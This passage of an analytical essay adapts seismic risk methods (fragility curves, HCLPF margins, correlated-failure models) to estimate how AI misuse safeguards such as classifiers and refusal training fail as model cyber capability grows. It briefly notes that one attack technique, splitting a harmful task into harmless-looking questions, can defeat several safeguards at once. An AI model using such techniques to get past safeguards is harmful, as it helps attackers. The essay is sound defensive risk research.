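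Other estimates are similar. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's estimates of 9.8 months for the period since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. For models from the past year, AISI also found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

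In the next table, the best open-weight model today has a 2-hour cyber horizon, and each year 100 intruders use the best open-weight model then available to try to reach the valuable machines.

| Doubling time | Horizon after a year | Successes in the year |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 2 h | 8 |
| 8 months | 5.7 h | 20 |
| 4.7 months | 12 h | 33 |
| 2.9 months | 35 h | 51 |

If companies' defences stay as they are, a risk estimate that uses today's capability for the whole year is therefore too low by a factor of 2.5 to 6.

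If open-weight models stay six months behind closed models, an analyst can forecast their capabilities over the next six months from closed models' existing test results instead of extrapolating. The lag is a less reliable guide after a jump in closed-model capability. AISI cautioned that its measured lag did not show whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, though by October GLM-5.3 had nearly matched them on Epoch AI's index.

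### How many attempts

All three calculations need N, the number of attacks. N probably depends on how capable the models are, since people are more likely to try something that is easy and likely to work. Seismic analysts don't have this problem, because the frequency of earthquakes does not depend on how fragile the plant is.

The evidence for this is mostly qualitative. In a June 2026 advisory quoted in The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026), the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors". In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described incidents in which attackers used AI agents to probe many of an organisation's internet-facing systems in quick succession (Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*). It said that neither the weaknesses nor the tools were new, but that attackers could now work faster and more persistently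 at low cost by using cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to closed ones.

Prices support the same conclusion. A run of 100 million tokens cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. AISI found the two models comparable on short cyber tasks, though DeepSeek V4-Pro was weaker in AISI's longer simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

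Nobody appears to publish a yearly count of AI-assisted attempts, so the analyst has to assume a relationship, for instance

N(c) = N₀ × (c / c₀)^k

where N₀ is the yearly number of attempts at today's capability c₀. If k is 0, attempts stay constant. If k is 0.5, a fourfold rise in the time horizon doubles them. With k at 0.5, the successes in the table rise from 20, 33 and 51 to 28, 60 and 139. The faster the growth in capability, the more the assumption about attempts matters, and with a doubling time of 2.9 months it matters more than anything else in the calculation.

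N and P must also describe the same people. If cheap models bring in many beginners, N rises but the average chance of success falls, so multiplying the new N by the old P overestimates the harm. Giving each type of attacker its own N and its own curve, as SaferAI's scenarios do, is safer. SaferAI's experts also estimated the number of attackers separately at each capability level, which is one way to replace the invented k.

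### Short records and experts who disagree

Seismologists also work from limited records. They extrapolate from short catalogues to very rare shaking, and they have to estimate the largest earthquake each source can produce. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency considers that estimate especially hard to make in places such as Europe, where big earthquakes are rare and often strike on faults that nobody had recognised as active.

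The record for AI cyber capability covers about two years. AISI's trend depends on a small number of models, and on only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. When AISI left out any one model, its 4.7-month estimate moved only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range shows that the existing data were consistent, but not that the trend would continue, and the next two models broke the trend.

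Seismologists extrapolate from common small earthquakes to rare large ones, and assume that the underlying process is stable. Capability forecasters extrapolate into the future, and the process they are forecasting changes with investment, computing power and new training methods. However, their forecasts are easier to check. A forecast of next spring's cyber horizon can be checked next spring, if the tests are hard enough to measure it, whereas checking a hazard curve could take 10,000 years.

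Seismologists have a formal procedure for handling disagreements between experts without trying to make them agree. It is named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 1997. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the procedure accounts for all significant sources of uncertainty and for differences in expert judgement, and specialists widely accept it as the state of the art. In its more demanding forms, some experts argue for particular models, others evaluate and weight those models, and independent reviewers follow the work from the start.

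Applying the procedure to capability would require a common set of test results at several token budgets, including results for unreleased models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the scores he compares sooner, using private models. Experts would then argue for different paths, such as a return to the 4.7-month trend or a lasting acceleration. The evaluators would need to have no stake in the answer, which is difficult when companies hold much of the best data and expertise. If the evaluators gave weights of 20%, 50% and 30% to doubling times of 8, 4.7 and 2.9 months, the expected number of successful intruders in the example would be 36, assuming a constant number of attempts. They would publish the range from 20 to 51 with that figure.

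The main obstacle is time, because a full seismic study can take many years, and an AI time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows 34-fold in two years. A panel on AI capability would therefore have to be permanent. It could settle the definitions, the tests and the rules for weighting once, then revise the weights every few months according to how well each path had predicted the latest models. Seismologists can't revise weights this way for rare earthquakes, but the weights for AI could eventually depend more on track records than on judgement.

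### A yearly frequency for a capability level

Giving a yearly frequency for a capability level that, once reached, stays reached is the clearest sign of misusing the hazard curve. Shaking above 0.3 g can occur "once in 10,000 years" because the shaking stops and may happen again. It makes no sense to say that an 8-hour open-weight model occurs "once in five years", since the model remains available after it arrives.

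Suppose experts see a 20% chance each year that open-weight models will reach an 8-hour horizon, if they have not done so already. At that level, ten intruders a year attempt an attack and half of them succeed. Below it, for simplicity, no attacks succeed. An analyst who treats the 20% as a hazard frequency multiplies 0.2 by 10 by 0.5 and reports one successful attack a year, or five in five years. But the actual rate is zero until the model appears and five a year afterwards. If the model appears at the start of a year, attackers will have it for 2.3 of the first five years on average, so the expected number of successful attacks is about 12. Over ten years the expected number is 32, but the analyst's method gives 10.

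Yearly frequencies are still appropriate for repeated events, such as attempts, successful attacks or new releases. For a capability level, the analyst should instead give the probability that models will have reached it by a stated date.

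## Combining the curves when failures share a cause

The hypothetical developer can now combine its failure curves, success curves and capability distribution into a chance of harm. The analyst must first multiply together every safeguard's chance of failing and every harm step's chance of succeeding at each capability level, and then average the products over the capability distribution. Seismic analysts work in the same order. Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues (2017) explain in *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)* that analysts calculate the chance of a whole accident at each level of shaking and bring in the hazard curve last.

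### Multiplying at each level before averaging

Suppose the developer is forecasting the risk from its next model. The model's cyber time horizon could be 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 hours, and the developer gives these levels weights of 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10. Harm occurs only if a classifier (safeguard A) fails, the model's refusal training (safeguard B) fails, and the attacker then breaks into a well-defended network (harm step C).

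All three have plain lognormal curves for an attacker of fixed skill and time. A has a median of 32 hours and a beta of 0.8, B has a median of 64 hours and a beta of 1.0, and C has a median of 16 hours and a beta of 0.7. The curve for C assumes that the attacker already has the model's help. With wᵢ for the weight of level cᵢ, the chance of harm is

P = Σ wᵢ × F_A(cᵢ) × F_B(cᵢ) × S_C(cᵢ)

| Capability | Weight | A fails | B fails | C succeeds | All three | Weight × all three |
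|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h | 0.10 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.4% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 8 h | 0.25 | 4.2% | 1.9% | 16.1% | 0.013% | 0.003% |
| 16 h | 0.30 | 19.3% | 8.3% | 50.0% | 0.80% | 0.24% |
| 32 h | 0.25 | 50.0% | 24.4% | 83.9% | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| 64 h | 0.10 | 80.7% | 50.0% | 97.6% | 39.4% | 3.9% |
| Weighted average | | 27.4% | 14.1% | 50.0% | 6.7% | |

The chance of harm is 6.7%. Averaging each curve first and then multiplying the three averages would give 27.4% × 14.1% × 50.0% = 1.9%, which is too low by a factor of 3.5.

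The averages mislead because bad outcomes tend to occur together. B fails 14% of the time overall but 28% of the time when A has failed, because A mostly fails when the model is very capable, and B is weaker then too. If both have failed, the model is probably at 32 or 64 hours, so the chance that C succeeds is 89% instead of 50%. Multiplying 27.4% by 28% and 89% gives 6.7% again, allowing for rounding.

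Multiplying the averages can also overstate the risk. Suppose B improves as the model becomes more capable, perhaps because the model gets better at recognising disguised requests, and B's chance of failure falls from 50% at 4 hours to 0.3% at 64 hours. B's average is still 14.1%, and multiplying the averages still gives 1.9%, but the correct answer is now 0.5%. The same three averages can therefore produce a chance of harm of either 0.5% or 6.7%, so outsiders cannot calculate the risk if a developer publishes only average failure rates.

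In seismic work the error can be far larger. At the invented site, one water tank fails about 19 times in a million years. If a second tank has the same fragility curve, multiplying the two yearly chances gives one year in about 2.8 billion in which both fail. Multiplying the tanks' chances of failure at each level of shaking, then averaging over the levels, gives 8.6 joint failures in a million years, about 24,000 times as many. The gap is wider than in the developer's example because earthquakes strong enough to break a tank are very rare, whereas the top two capability levels have a combined weight of 0.35.

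### How much the top levels contribute

The 32-hour and 64-hour levels account for about 96% of the 6.7% chance of harm, and the 64-hour level alone accounts for 58% with a weight of only 0.10. Under the rule in the IAEA guide, the analyst should add a higher level because the contributions are still rising at the top of the table. Moving a weight of 0.02 from 64 hours to 128 hours raises the chance of harm by about a tenth, and the contributions then fall at the last level, as they should.

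If the model turns out to be twice as capable at every level and the safeguards stay the same, the chance of harm triples to about 20%. Strengthening A and B so that their medians also double lowers it to 7.4%. It stays above the original 6.7% because step C has become easier, and the developer cannot strengthen other companies' networks.

Adding safeguards also reduces risk less than you would expect from their average failure rates. Suppose the developer adds a safeguard D with the same curve as A, which fails 27% of the time on average. Even if D is independent of the others at each level, the chance of harm falls only by a third, to 4.5%, rather than by 73%, because most of the risk comes from levels at which D fails at least half the time.

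Budnitz and colleagues describe the same effect in nuclear plants. One of their example components has a 16% chance of failing at 0.85 g. Two such components whose failures are independent have a 2.5% chance of both failing, so the spare cuts the risk sixfold. At 2.5 g, the chance of failure is 96% for one component and 91% for both, so the spare barely reduces the risk.

### The Reed-McCann method

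So far the example assumes conditional independence, meaning that A, B and C fail independently of one another once the capability level is fixed. Identical tanks have some leftover dependence. They tend to fail together even at a fixed level of shaking, because they stand on the same ground, respond to the same frequencies and may share an unnoticed flaw.

Most seismic analysts have handled shared causes of failure with a rule of thumb that goes back to the engineer Michael Bohn: identical components standing side by side always fail together, and all others fail independently. Budnitz and colleagues reviewed ten plant assessments to see whether this assumption matters. Changing it typically changed the estimated frequency of core damage by 30% to 60%, and in some plants by nearly a factor of two. The estimated frequency of some important accident sequences changed by a factor of two to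 four.

For the few cases in which the choice matters, they recommend a method that Reed, McCann and colleagues proposed in 1985. The analyst lists the sources of variation behind each component's beta R and beta U, and decides which of them affect both components. Since squares of betas add, removing the shared part leaves

separate beta = √(beta² − shared beta²)

Their worked example has two identical water tanks, and the system fails only if both do. Each tank has a median capacity of 0.7 g, a beta R of 0.20 and a beta U of 0.30, the same values as the invented tank. They assume a shared part of 0.15 in each beta. The separate part is then √(0.20² − 0.15²) = 0.13 for beta R and √(0.30² − 0.15²) = 0.26 for beta U.

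The calculation has two stages. The first deals with lack of knowledge. The analyst draws a possible median for each tank, using the separate beta U of 0.26, and then multiplies both medians by one shared factor, drawn from a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a beta of 0.15. Budnitz and colleagues made ten such draws, including these four:

| Draw | Tank A alone | Tank B alone | Shared factor | Tank A's median | Tank B's median |
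|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 g | 0.64 g | 1.30 | 1.08 g | 0.83 g |
| 3 | 0.66 g | 0.30 g | 0.99 | 0.65 g | 0.30 g |
| 8 | 1.05 g | 1.17 g | 0.80 | 0.84 g | 0.94 g |
| 9 | 0.35 g | 0.69 g | 0.82 | 0.29 g | 0.57 g |

The second stage deals with randomness. For each draw, the analyst calculates the chance that both tanks fail at ground acceleration a. A shared factor x again raises or lowers both capacities, this time because of the particular earthquake. Once x is fixed, the two failures are independent, so the analyst multiplies their chances and then averages over x:

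P(both fail at a) = ∫ Φ( ln(a / (x × m_A)) / 0.13 ) × Φ( ln(a / (x × m_B)) / 0.13 ) × p(x) dx

m_A and m_B are the two medians from the draw, and p(x) is the lognormal density of x, with a median of 1 and a beta of 0.15. The order of operations is the same as before, with x in the role of capability. The analyst averages the ten resulting curves to get the fragility curve for the pair, then combines it with the hazard curve in the usual way.

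Budnitz and colleagues compared the result with those of other methods:

| Method | How it treats dependence | Joint failures per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Full independence | Multiplies the two chances | 1.61 |
| Reed-McCann | Splits each beta, with shared parts of 0.15 | 1.90 |
| Split fraction of 0.5 | Assumes full dependence half the time and independence otherwise | 2.69 |
| Assigned conditional probability | An engineer judges how likely B is to fail if A has | 2.71 |
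| Mankamo model | Raises one tank's failure chance to a power between 1 and 2 | 3.16 |
| Split fraction of 0.8 | Assumes full dependence 80% of the time | 3.34 |
| Full dependence | If one tank fails, so does the other | 3.77 |

Ten draws are too few to estimate the joint failure rate reliably. When Budnitz and colleagues raised the shared part of beta R from 0.15 to 0.18, the rate fell from 2.88 to 2.36 per million years. More sharing should raise the rate, so the fall is probably sampling noise. Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu (2026) reproduced the two-tank example in *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis* and found that the results stabilize with 30 draws or more.

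In many cases the analyst doesn't need to sample. In *Theoretical comparison of models for a seismically induced joint failure probability*, Soga, Higo and Miura (2022) proved that splitting betas in this way is a special case of assuming a positive correlation between the logarithms of the components' capacities. Standard software can calculate the joint failure probability directly from that correlation. For the two tanks, the correlation is (0.15² + 0.15²) / (0.20² + 0.30²) ≈ 0.35. With the invented site's hazard curve, this gives 10.4 joint failures per million years, compared with 8.6 under independence and 18.9 under full dependence. The increase over independence is about a fifth, close to the 18% that Budnitz and colleagues found for a different site.

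### Two safeguards with a shared weakness

Suppose safeguards A and B have a shared part of 0.5. The separate parts are then √(0.8² − 0.5²) ≈ 0.62 for A and √(1.0² − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87 for B, and the correlation between their log capacities is 0.5² / (0.8 × 1.0) ≈ 0.31. The curves for A and B on their own stay exactly the same. This table gives the chance of harm at each level, with step C still independent of both safeguards:

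| Capability | A and B independent | Shared part of 0.5 | A and B fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 h | 0.013% | 0.047% | 0.30% |
| 16 h | 0.80% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| 32 h | 10.2% | 13.5% | 20.5% |
| 64 h | 39.4% | 42.7% | 48.8% |
| Average over all five levels | 6.7% | 8.1% | 11.3% |

The shared part raises the chance of harm from 6.7% to about 8.1%. Its effect is largest where failures are unlikely. It doubles the chance of harm at 16 hours but raises it by only a twelfth at 64 hours, where both safeguards are likely to fail anyway. The experts whom Budnitz and colleagues consulted similarly judged that, in nuclear plants, dependence matters most where the chance of failure is between about 5% and 35%.

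In this example, multiplying the averages is a worse mistake than ignoring leftover dependence. Even full dependence between A and B would raise the result by a factor of 1.7, compared with the factor of 3.5 from multiplying the averages. This would not hold if the developer expected its model to stay at 8 hours, because full dependence there multiplies the risk by more than 20.

Safeguards could share a weakness for several reasons. If the developer trained the classifier and the refusals on the same collection of harmful requests, both may miss a kind of request that the collection lacks. If two safeguards use classifiers from one vendor, an error in the vendor's model weakens both. One attack technique may also work against both, such as spreading a harmful task over many harmless-looking questions.

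A gap in the training data is unknown to the developer, so it belongs in the shared part of beta U. Insight varies from one attacker to the next, so it belongs in beta R. Soga and colleagues found that moving spread between beta U and beta R does not change the average joint failure probability. It does change how the analyst should report the uncertainty, because a gap in the training data would help every attacker who found it.

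Some influences make one failure more likely and another less likely. A heavy disguise that gets a request past the classifier may also confuse the model and make its answers less useful to the attacker at step C. The Reed-McCann method cannot represent this, because a shared factor always moves both capacities the same way. Soga and colleagues recommend an older model, developed in an American research programme of the late 1970s, that specifies the correlations directly and allows negative ones. It also handles a weakness shared by three or more safeguards, whereas the original Reed-McCann method considers only pairs.

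The size of the shared part is mostly a matter of judgement. Budnitz and colleagues hoped to estimate it from data but concluded the data were inadequate. Most shake-table tests stop before anything breaks, and the few that continue usually have only one item on the table. At a workshop, they asked experts how likely a second large tank is to fail if an identical one beside it has failed. Near the lower end of the fragility curve, most answered 10% to 30%, because workers build such tanks on site and no two are quite alike. One expert thought 50% to 70%. For identical electrical cabinets, the answers were around 70% to 90%.

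AI developers can run a test that seismic engineers lack, by having the same people attack both safeguards separately at one capability level. In the example, if 100 testers work at the 32-hour level, about 50 will break A and 24 will break B. About 12 will break both if the failures are independent, and about 16 if the shared part of 0.5 is all randomness between attackers. Chance typically moves this count up or down by about two, so a test with 100 people would have roughly an even chance of detecting the dependence. It would take a lot of expert time to estimate one number, and would still miss any shared weakness that none of the testers thought of exploiting.

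### When full dependence is the cautious assumption

An analyst who cannot estimate the shared part can assume full dependence, but this is cautious only when every safeguard must fail before harm can occur. When the failure of any one is enough, full dependence gives the lowest possible risk, because the failures coincide instead of giving the attacker several separate chances. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warns analysts about this and advises them to look for the most realistic model instead.

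If the developer offers its model through a chat app guarded only by A and a programming interface guarded only by B, an attacker needs to get past just one safeguard. At the 32-hour level, the chance that at least one fails is 62% if the failures are independent, 58% with the shared part of 0.5, and 50% if they are fully dependent. The 50% is A's own chance of failure, so in that case the programming interface adds no risk.

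Budnitz and colleagues give a similar case, in which a system has three different components and fails if any one of them fails. The system fails 7.8 times per million years if the component failures are independent, 6.5 times if they are partially dependent and 4.3 times if they are fully dependent.

Korlapati and colleagues at the engineering firm Rizzo International tested this on equipment in a real nuclear plant. Analysts often give a group of components the fragility curve of its weakest member, which assumes full dependence. One group they tested was two motor control centres (cabinets that supply and switch electric motors) on different floors. The weaker had a median capacity of 1.22 g, but the pair, counted as failed if either centre failed, had a median of 1.13 g. In the supports of a steam generator, the two weakest parts had medians of 1.36 g and 1.35 g, and the combined median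 was 1.23 g.

These reductions of 7% and 9% are modest, but they mean the equipment is weaker than the supposedly cautious method implied. The effect is largest when the components have similar capacities, and it shrinks when one is much weaker than the others and nearly always fails first. For the developer's two products, an attacker has an even chance of getting past at least one guard at a capability of about 26 hours if the guards are independent and 27 hours with the shared part, compared with 32 hours for A.

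Real risk models usually contain both arrangements. An attacker may need to defeat two safeguards on one route but have several routes to choose from, so no single assumption is cautious for the whole model. Budnitz and colleagues suggest starting with the standard assumptions, recalculating with the opposite ones, and doing a detailed analysis only where the result changes noticeably. They also warn against analysing only the cases where more detail is likely to lower the estimated risk.

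### Why the rare-event shortcut fails at high capability

When an accident can happen by several routes, analysts of ordinary breakdowns often add up the routes' probabilities. This shortcut, called the rare-event approximation, double-counts cases in which more than one route occurs, but the overlap is negligible if each has a probability of one in a thousand. The approximation becomes inaccurate when failures are common, as they are in strong earthquakes and with very capable models.

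Suppose an attacker must get past either A or B and then succeed at step C. The two routes are A followed by C and B followed by C.

| Capability | Adding the two routes | Correct chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 h | 0.97% | 0.96% |
| 16 h | 13.8% | 13.0% |
| 32 h | 62% | 52% |
| 64 h | 128% | 88% |
| Average over all five levels | 33% | 26% |

Adding the two routes' probabilities is nearly exact at 8 hours, but at 64 hours it gives a total above 100%. The error is largest at the levels that contribute most to the risk, so the average is about a quarter too high. Subtracting the chance that both routes succeed from the sum gives the correct figure.

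A related shortcut leaves out the probability that a safeguard holds. Suppose the developer wants to know how often A will fail while B holds, because B would then alert the security team. At 8 hours, B holds 98% of the time, so A's failure rate is a good approximation. At 64 hours, A fails 81% of the time but B holds only half the time, so the shortcut gives 81% when the right answer is 40%.

These errors also occur in practice. Lim (2021) reports that methods based on the rare-event approximation significantly overestimate the frequency of core damage in the nuclear industry's seismic models, and Kim and Kim (2022) urge caution in using it and related approximations. Plant analysts still rely on such shortcuts because their models can contain too many combinations of failures to calculate exactly. A model of AI misuse with a total of 12 safeguards and harm steps has only 4,096 combinations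 of failure and success at each capability level. A computer can add up the exact probabilities of all of them, so the developer doesn't need the shortcut.

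## Stating the result as a capability margin

The 6.7% chance of harm depends on the weights that the developer gave to five capability levels, and forecasters disagree widely about such weights. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem with hazard curves, and in the 1980s they developed the seismic margin assessment, which describes a plant's safety without one. It estimates the strongest ground acceleration that engineers are highly confident the plant can withstand. The equivalent for AI is the capability level up to which a set of safeguards keeps the chance of harm very low.

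### How a seismic margin assessment works

By the mid-1980s, seismologists suspected that the eastern United States could have stronger earthquakes than the designers of its nuclear plants had assumed. Hwang (1987), in *Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Seismic Margins Studies for Nuclear Power Plants*, explains that a full risk assessment could measure the plants' spare strength, but uncertain hazard estimates and subjective fragility estimates made its results less reliable. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) formed an expert panel in 1984 to develop a simpler method. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, soon produced its own version.

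Both methods replace the hazard curve with a single reference earthquake, for example one with a peak ground acceleration of 0.3 g. Engineers list the equipment the plant needs to shut down safely, screen it as they would for a full risk assessment, and estimate an HCLPF for each item that remains. In the NRC's method, they use fault trees and event trees to find the combinations of failures that lead to core damage. In EPRI's method, they pick one set of systems that could bring the plant to a stable condition and hold it there for 72 hours. The HCLPF of the weakest component in that set is the plant's margin. If the margin is above the reference earthquake, the engineers usually judge it adequate.

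According to the NRC's *Guidance on Performing a Seismic Margin Assessment* (2012), about two-thirds of operating American plants used EPRI's simpler method for a review that the NRC requested in 1991. Two plants used the NRC's method, and the rest did a full risk assessment. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC allowed some plants to use an improved version of its own method but rejected EPRI's method because it does not trace accident sequences.

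A margin does not include how often strong shaking occurs, so it cannot show whether earthquakes are a bigger danger than fires. Two plants with a margin of 0.3 g face very different risks if one site shakes that hard every 1,000 years and the other every 10,000. The traditional method also leaves out failures unrelated to shaking, such as an operator's mistake. The 2012 guidance tells engineers to include these failures and to report the HCLPF both with and without them.

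### The two HCLPF formulas

The HCLPF makes two cautious adjustments to the median capacity. Engineers are 95% confident that the true median is above Am × exp(−1.65 beta U). If the median is exactly there, the component has a 5% chance of failing at an acceleration lower by a further factor of exp(−1.65 beta R). Multiplying the two factors gives

HCLPF = Am × exp(−1.65 (beta R + beta U))

For the water tank, with a median of 0.7 g and betas of 0.20 and 0.30, the result is 0.31 g.

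When an analyst has only a composite beta, the usual substitute is the load at which the composite curve gives a 1% chance of failure:

Φ( ln(a / Am) / beta ) = 0.01

The function Φ equals 0.01 at −2.33, so ln(a / Am) = −2.33 beta, and therefore

HCLPF ≈ Am × exp(−2.33 beta)

This gives 0.30 g for the tank. The two formulas agree closely here because the tank's two betas are similar. If both betas equal b, the first formula lowers the logarithm of the median by 1.645 × 2b = 3.29b, and the second lowers it by 2.326 × √2 × b, which is also 3.29b. When the betas differ, the second formula gives the lower figure. For a safeguard with a median of 32 hours and a beta of 0.8 that is entirely randomness, the first formula gives about 8.5 hours and the second gives 5.0. An analyst who has not separated the two kinds of spread should therefore use the second formula.

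### Combining the margins of A, B and C

The developer has only composite betas for its two safeguards and the harm step, so it uses the second formula. This gives an HCLPF of 5.0 hours for classifier A, 6.2 hours for refusal training B and 3.1 hours for harm step C. For C, "failure" means that the attacker succeeds, so 3.1 hours is the capability at which an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into the network.

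Seismic engineers combine HCLPFs with a quick rule called the min-max method. They take the largest HCLPF if an accident requires every component to fail, because the accident cannot happen while the strongest component holds, and the smallest if one failure is enough. Harm here requires A, B and C all to fail, so the rule gives a margin of 6.2 hours.

At 6.2 hours, A fails 2% of the time, B fails 1% of the time, and the attacker succeeds at C 9% of the time. If the three are independent at that capability, all three fail in fewer than 2 of every 100,000 attempts. Their joint curve reaches 1% only at about 17 hours, where A, B and C fail 21%, 9% and 53% of the time. The rule does not count the protection that A and C add to B.

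The rule is exact when failures are fully dependent, because the chance that all three safeguards fail is then the chance that the strongest fails, which is B's 1%. Safeguards that share only some weaknesses have a margin between the two figures. The next table shows the margin recalculated with the same leftover dependence between A and B as before, a shared part of 0.5.

| What causes harm | Min-max rule | Joint curve, independent | Joint curve, shared part of 0.5 |
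|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C all fail | 6.2 h | 17 h | 14 h |
| A and B both fail | 6.2 h | 14 h | 11 h |
| Either A or B fails | 5.0 h | 4.4 h | 4.4 h |

In the last row, the rule puts the margin too high, because full dependence is not a cautious assumption when one failure is enough to make the whole system fail. The NRC warns that the rule can err either way when the HCLPFs are close together, and prefers that engineers calculate the joint curve. The rule causes little error when one component dominates, but the developer's three HCLPFs are within a factor of two of one another.

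Failures unrelated to capability can also make a margin misleading. If staff accidentally leave classifier A switched off 5% of the time, its chance of failure never drops below 5%, so A has no HCLPF. But the joint margin for A, B and C falls only from about 17 hours to 16, because the attacker must still get past B and C.

### What company thresholds state

The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies also attach consequences to capability levels. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None is specific to cyberattacks. When a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to access controls, red-teaming and classifiers at least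 as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, it extends these protections to more kinds of use. It also recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak such models reliably.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels". A model reaches the cyber level when it can help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Such a model needs stronger protection against theft of its weights. Before releasing it outside the company, Google must assess the remaining risk, write a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough) and have a governance body approve the result.

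Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model that could pose risks of severe harm until safeguards have sufficiently reduced those risks. A higher threshold, Critical, also requires safeguards during development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model then in development. It paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that the company broadly released GPT-6 Astra in September as its first Critical model, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

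None of the three companies states the capability at which a safeguard stops being adequate. Their thresholds mark where safeguards become necessary, whereas an HCLPF marks where existing ones stop being dependable. Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first ones, but does not say how much stronger they must become as the model behind them improves. Google's "safety buffer" is the closest thing to a margin. Google sets alert thresholds meant to warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it may test more often if progress makes the buffer too small. But the buffer measures the distance to the critical level, not to the point where safeguards fail, and Google gives no figure for it.

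Anthropic's 2023 policy required a similar buffer before a capability threshold and set it at sixfold. The company dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to establish how large the buffer should be. The same lack of data makes it hard to calculate a margin for a safeguard, but a developer could still publish a rough one with its assumptions. The hypothetical developer could state that, for an attacker of the tested skill and effort, the chance of harm stays below 1% for models with a cyber horizon of up to 14 hours, if A and B have a shared part of 0.5.

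### When a margin serves better than a probability

A margin is more useful when the developer can measure a model's capability but cannot forecast the capability of later ones. If its current model has an 8-hour cyber horizon, a margin of 14 hours allows for a little less than one doubling. At the doubling times of 2.9, 4.7 and 8 months used earlier, models would pass the margin in about 2, 4 or 6 months. The 14-hour figure does not depend on which doubling time is right. The developer can also use the margin as a trigger, by starting work on the next classifier when a model in training reaches, say, 8 hours. Regulators could check this trigger more easily than a probability that depends on weights chosen by the developer.

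But a margin can leave out most of the risk when the model's capability is uncertain. The developer's best guess for its next model is a horizon of 16 hours, just below the 17-hour margin for independent safeguards, so it could report that the safeguards pass. The chance of harm is still 6.7%, because the horizon could turn out to be 32 or 64 hours. A probability is also better for deciding whether a new safeguard is worth its cost, since a margin does not show how much harm the safeguard would prevent.

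A developer should choose the failure probability that defines its margin according to how many attempts it expects, rather than copy the 1% from nuclear practice. A nuclear plant rarely experiences shaking at its HCLPF, so a 1% chance of failure at that level adds little to the yearly risk. A popular AI model could face 1,000 serious attempts a year, and if each had a 1% chance of success, about ten would succeed.

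### How a guessed beta can undermine a margin

Classifier A's HCLPF of 5.0 hours lies far out on the lower tail of the curve, so in practice the analyst measures failures near the middle and uses beta to extrapolate. To show directly that A fails less than 1% of the time at 5 hours, the developer would need about 300 testers to try to break it and all fail. At 40 hours each, that is 12,000 hours of expert work.

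Small changes in beta then have large effects. With the median fixed at 32 hours, a beta of 0.5 puts A's HCLPF at 10 hours and a beta of 1.2 puts it at 2 hours. A beta of 2.0, about what METR's time horizons implied for individual software tasks, puts it at 18 minutes. In seismic work, the NRC gives typical composite betas of 0.3 to 0.6, depending on the equipment and its location in the building. Across that range, the HCLPF changes only by a factor of two. AI safeguards have no comparable record, so there is no reliable generic beta to use.

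The shape of the curve is another assumption. Hwang plotted a normal and a lognormal fragility curve with the same statistics and found large differences in the lower tail. If the average capacity is 1.0 g and the spread is 0.3 g, the probability of failure reaches 1% at about 0.3 g on the normal curve and 0.5 g on the lognormal one. Both curves might fit test results near the middle equally well.

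Seismic engineers often work in the other direction. They estimate the HCLPF from cautious design rules, choose a generic beta, and calculate the median as HCLPF × exp(2.33 beta). A beta that is too large then makes the component look stronger, because it raises the median. If the developer were confident that A holds at 5 hours, a beta of 0.5 would give a median of 16 hours, and a beta of 1.0 would give 51 hours. Anup and Talaat, in *An Improved Hybrid Method to Develop Seismic Fragilities*, found that the HCLPF estimate can also be too high when the load on a component is much more variable than its strength. They calculate the median separately, derive the betas from the two points, and check that the spread is not implausibly small.

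The developer can do something similar by testing A at two capability levels. If testers break it half the time with a 32-hour model and 19% of the time with a 16-hour model, beta is ln 2 / 0.87 ≈ 0.8. This estimate is better than a guess, but with 20 testers at the 16-hour level, the 90% interval for beta runs from about 0.4 to 1.7, even if the developer knows the median exactly. A's HCLPF could then be anywhere from 12 hours down to 40 minutes.

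The joint margin is much less sensitive to A's beta. Over the same range of betas, the capability at which A, B and C all fail together 1% of the time varies only from about 15 to 20 hours, assuming they fail independently. At those capabilities, A fails often enough for a few dozen testers to measure its failure rate. The developer should therefore spend its testing budget at the capabilities where the joint curve approaches 1%, and publish the margin as a range.

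## Where attackers and safeguards do not behave like earthquakes and buildings

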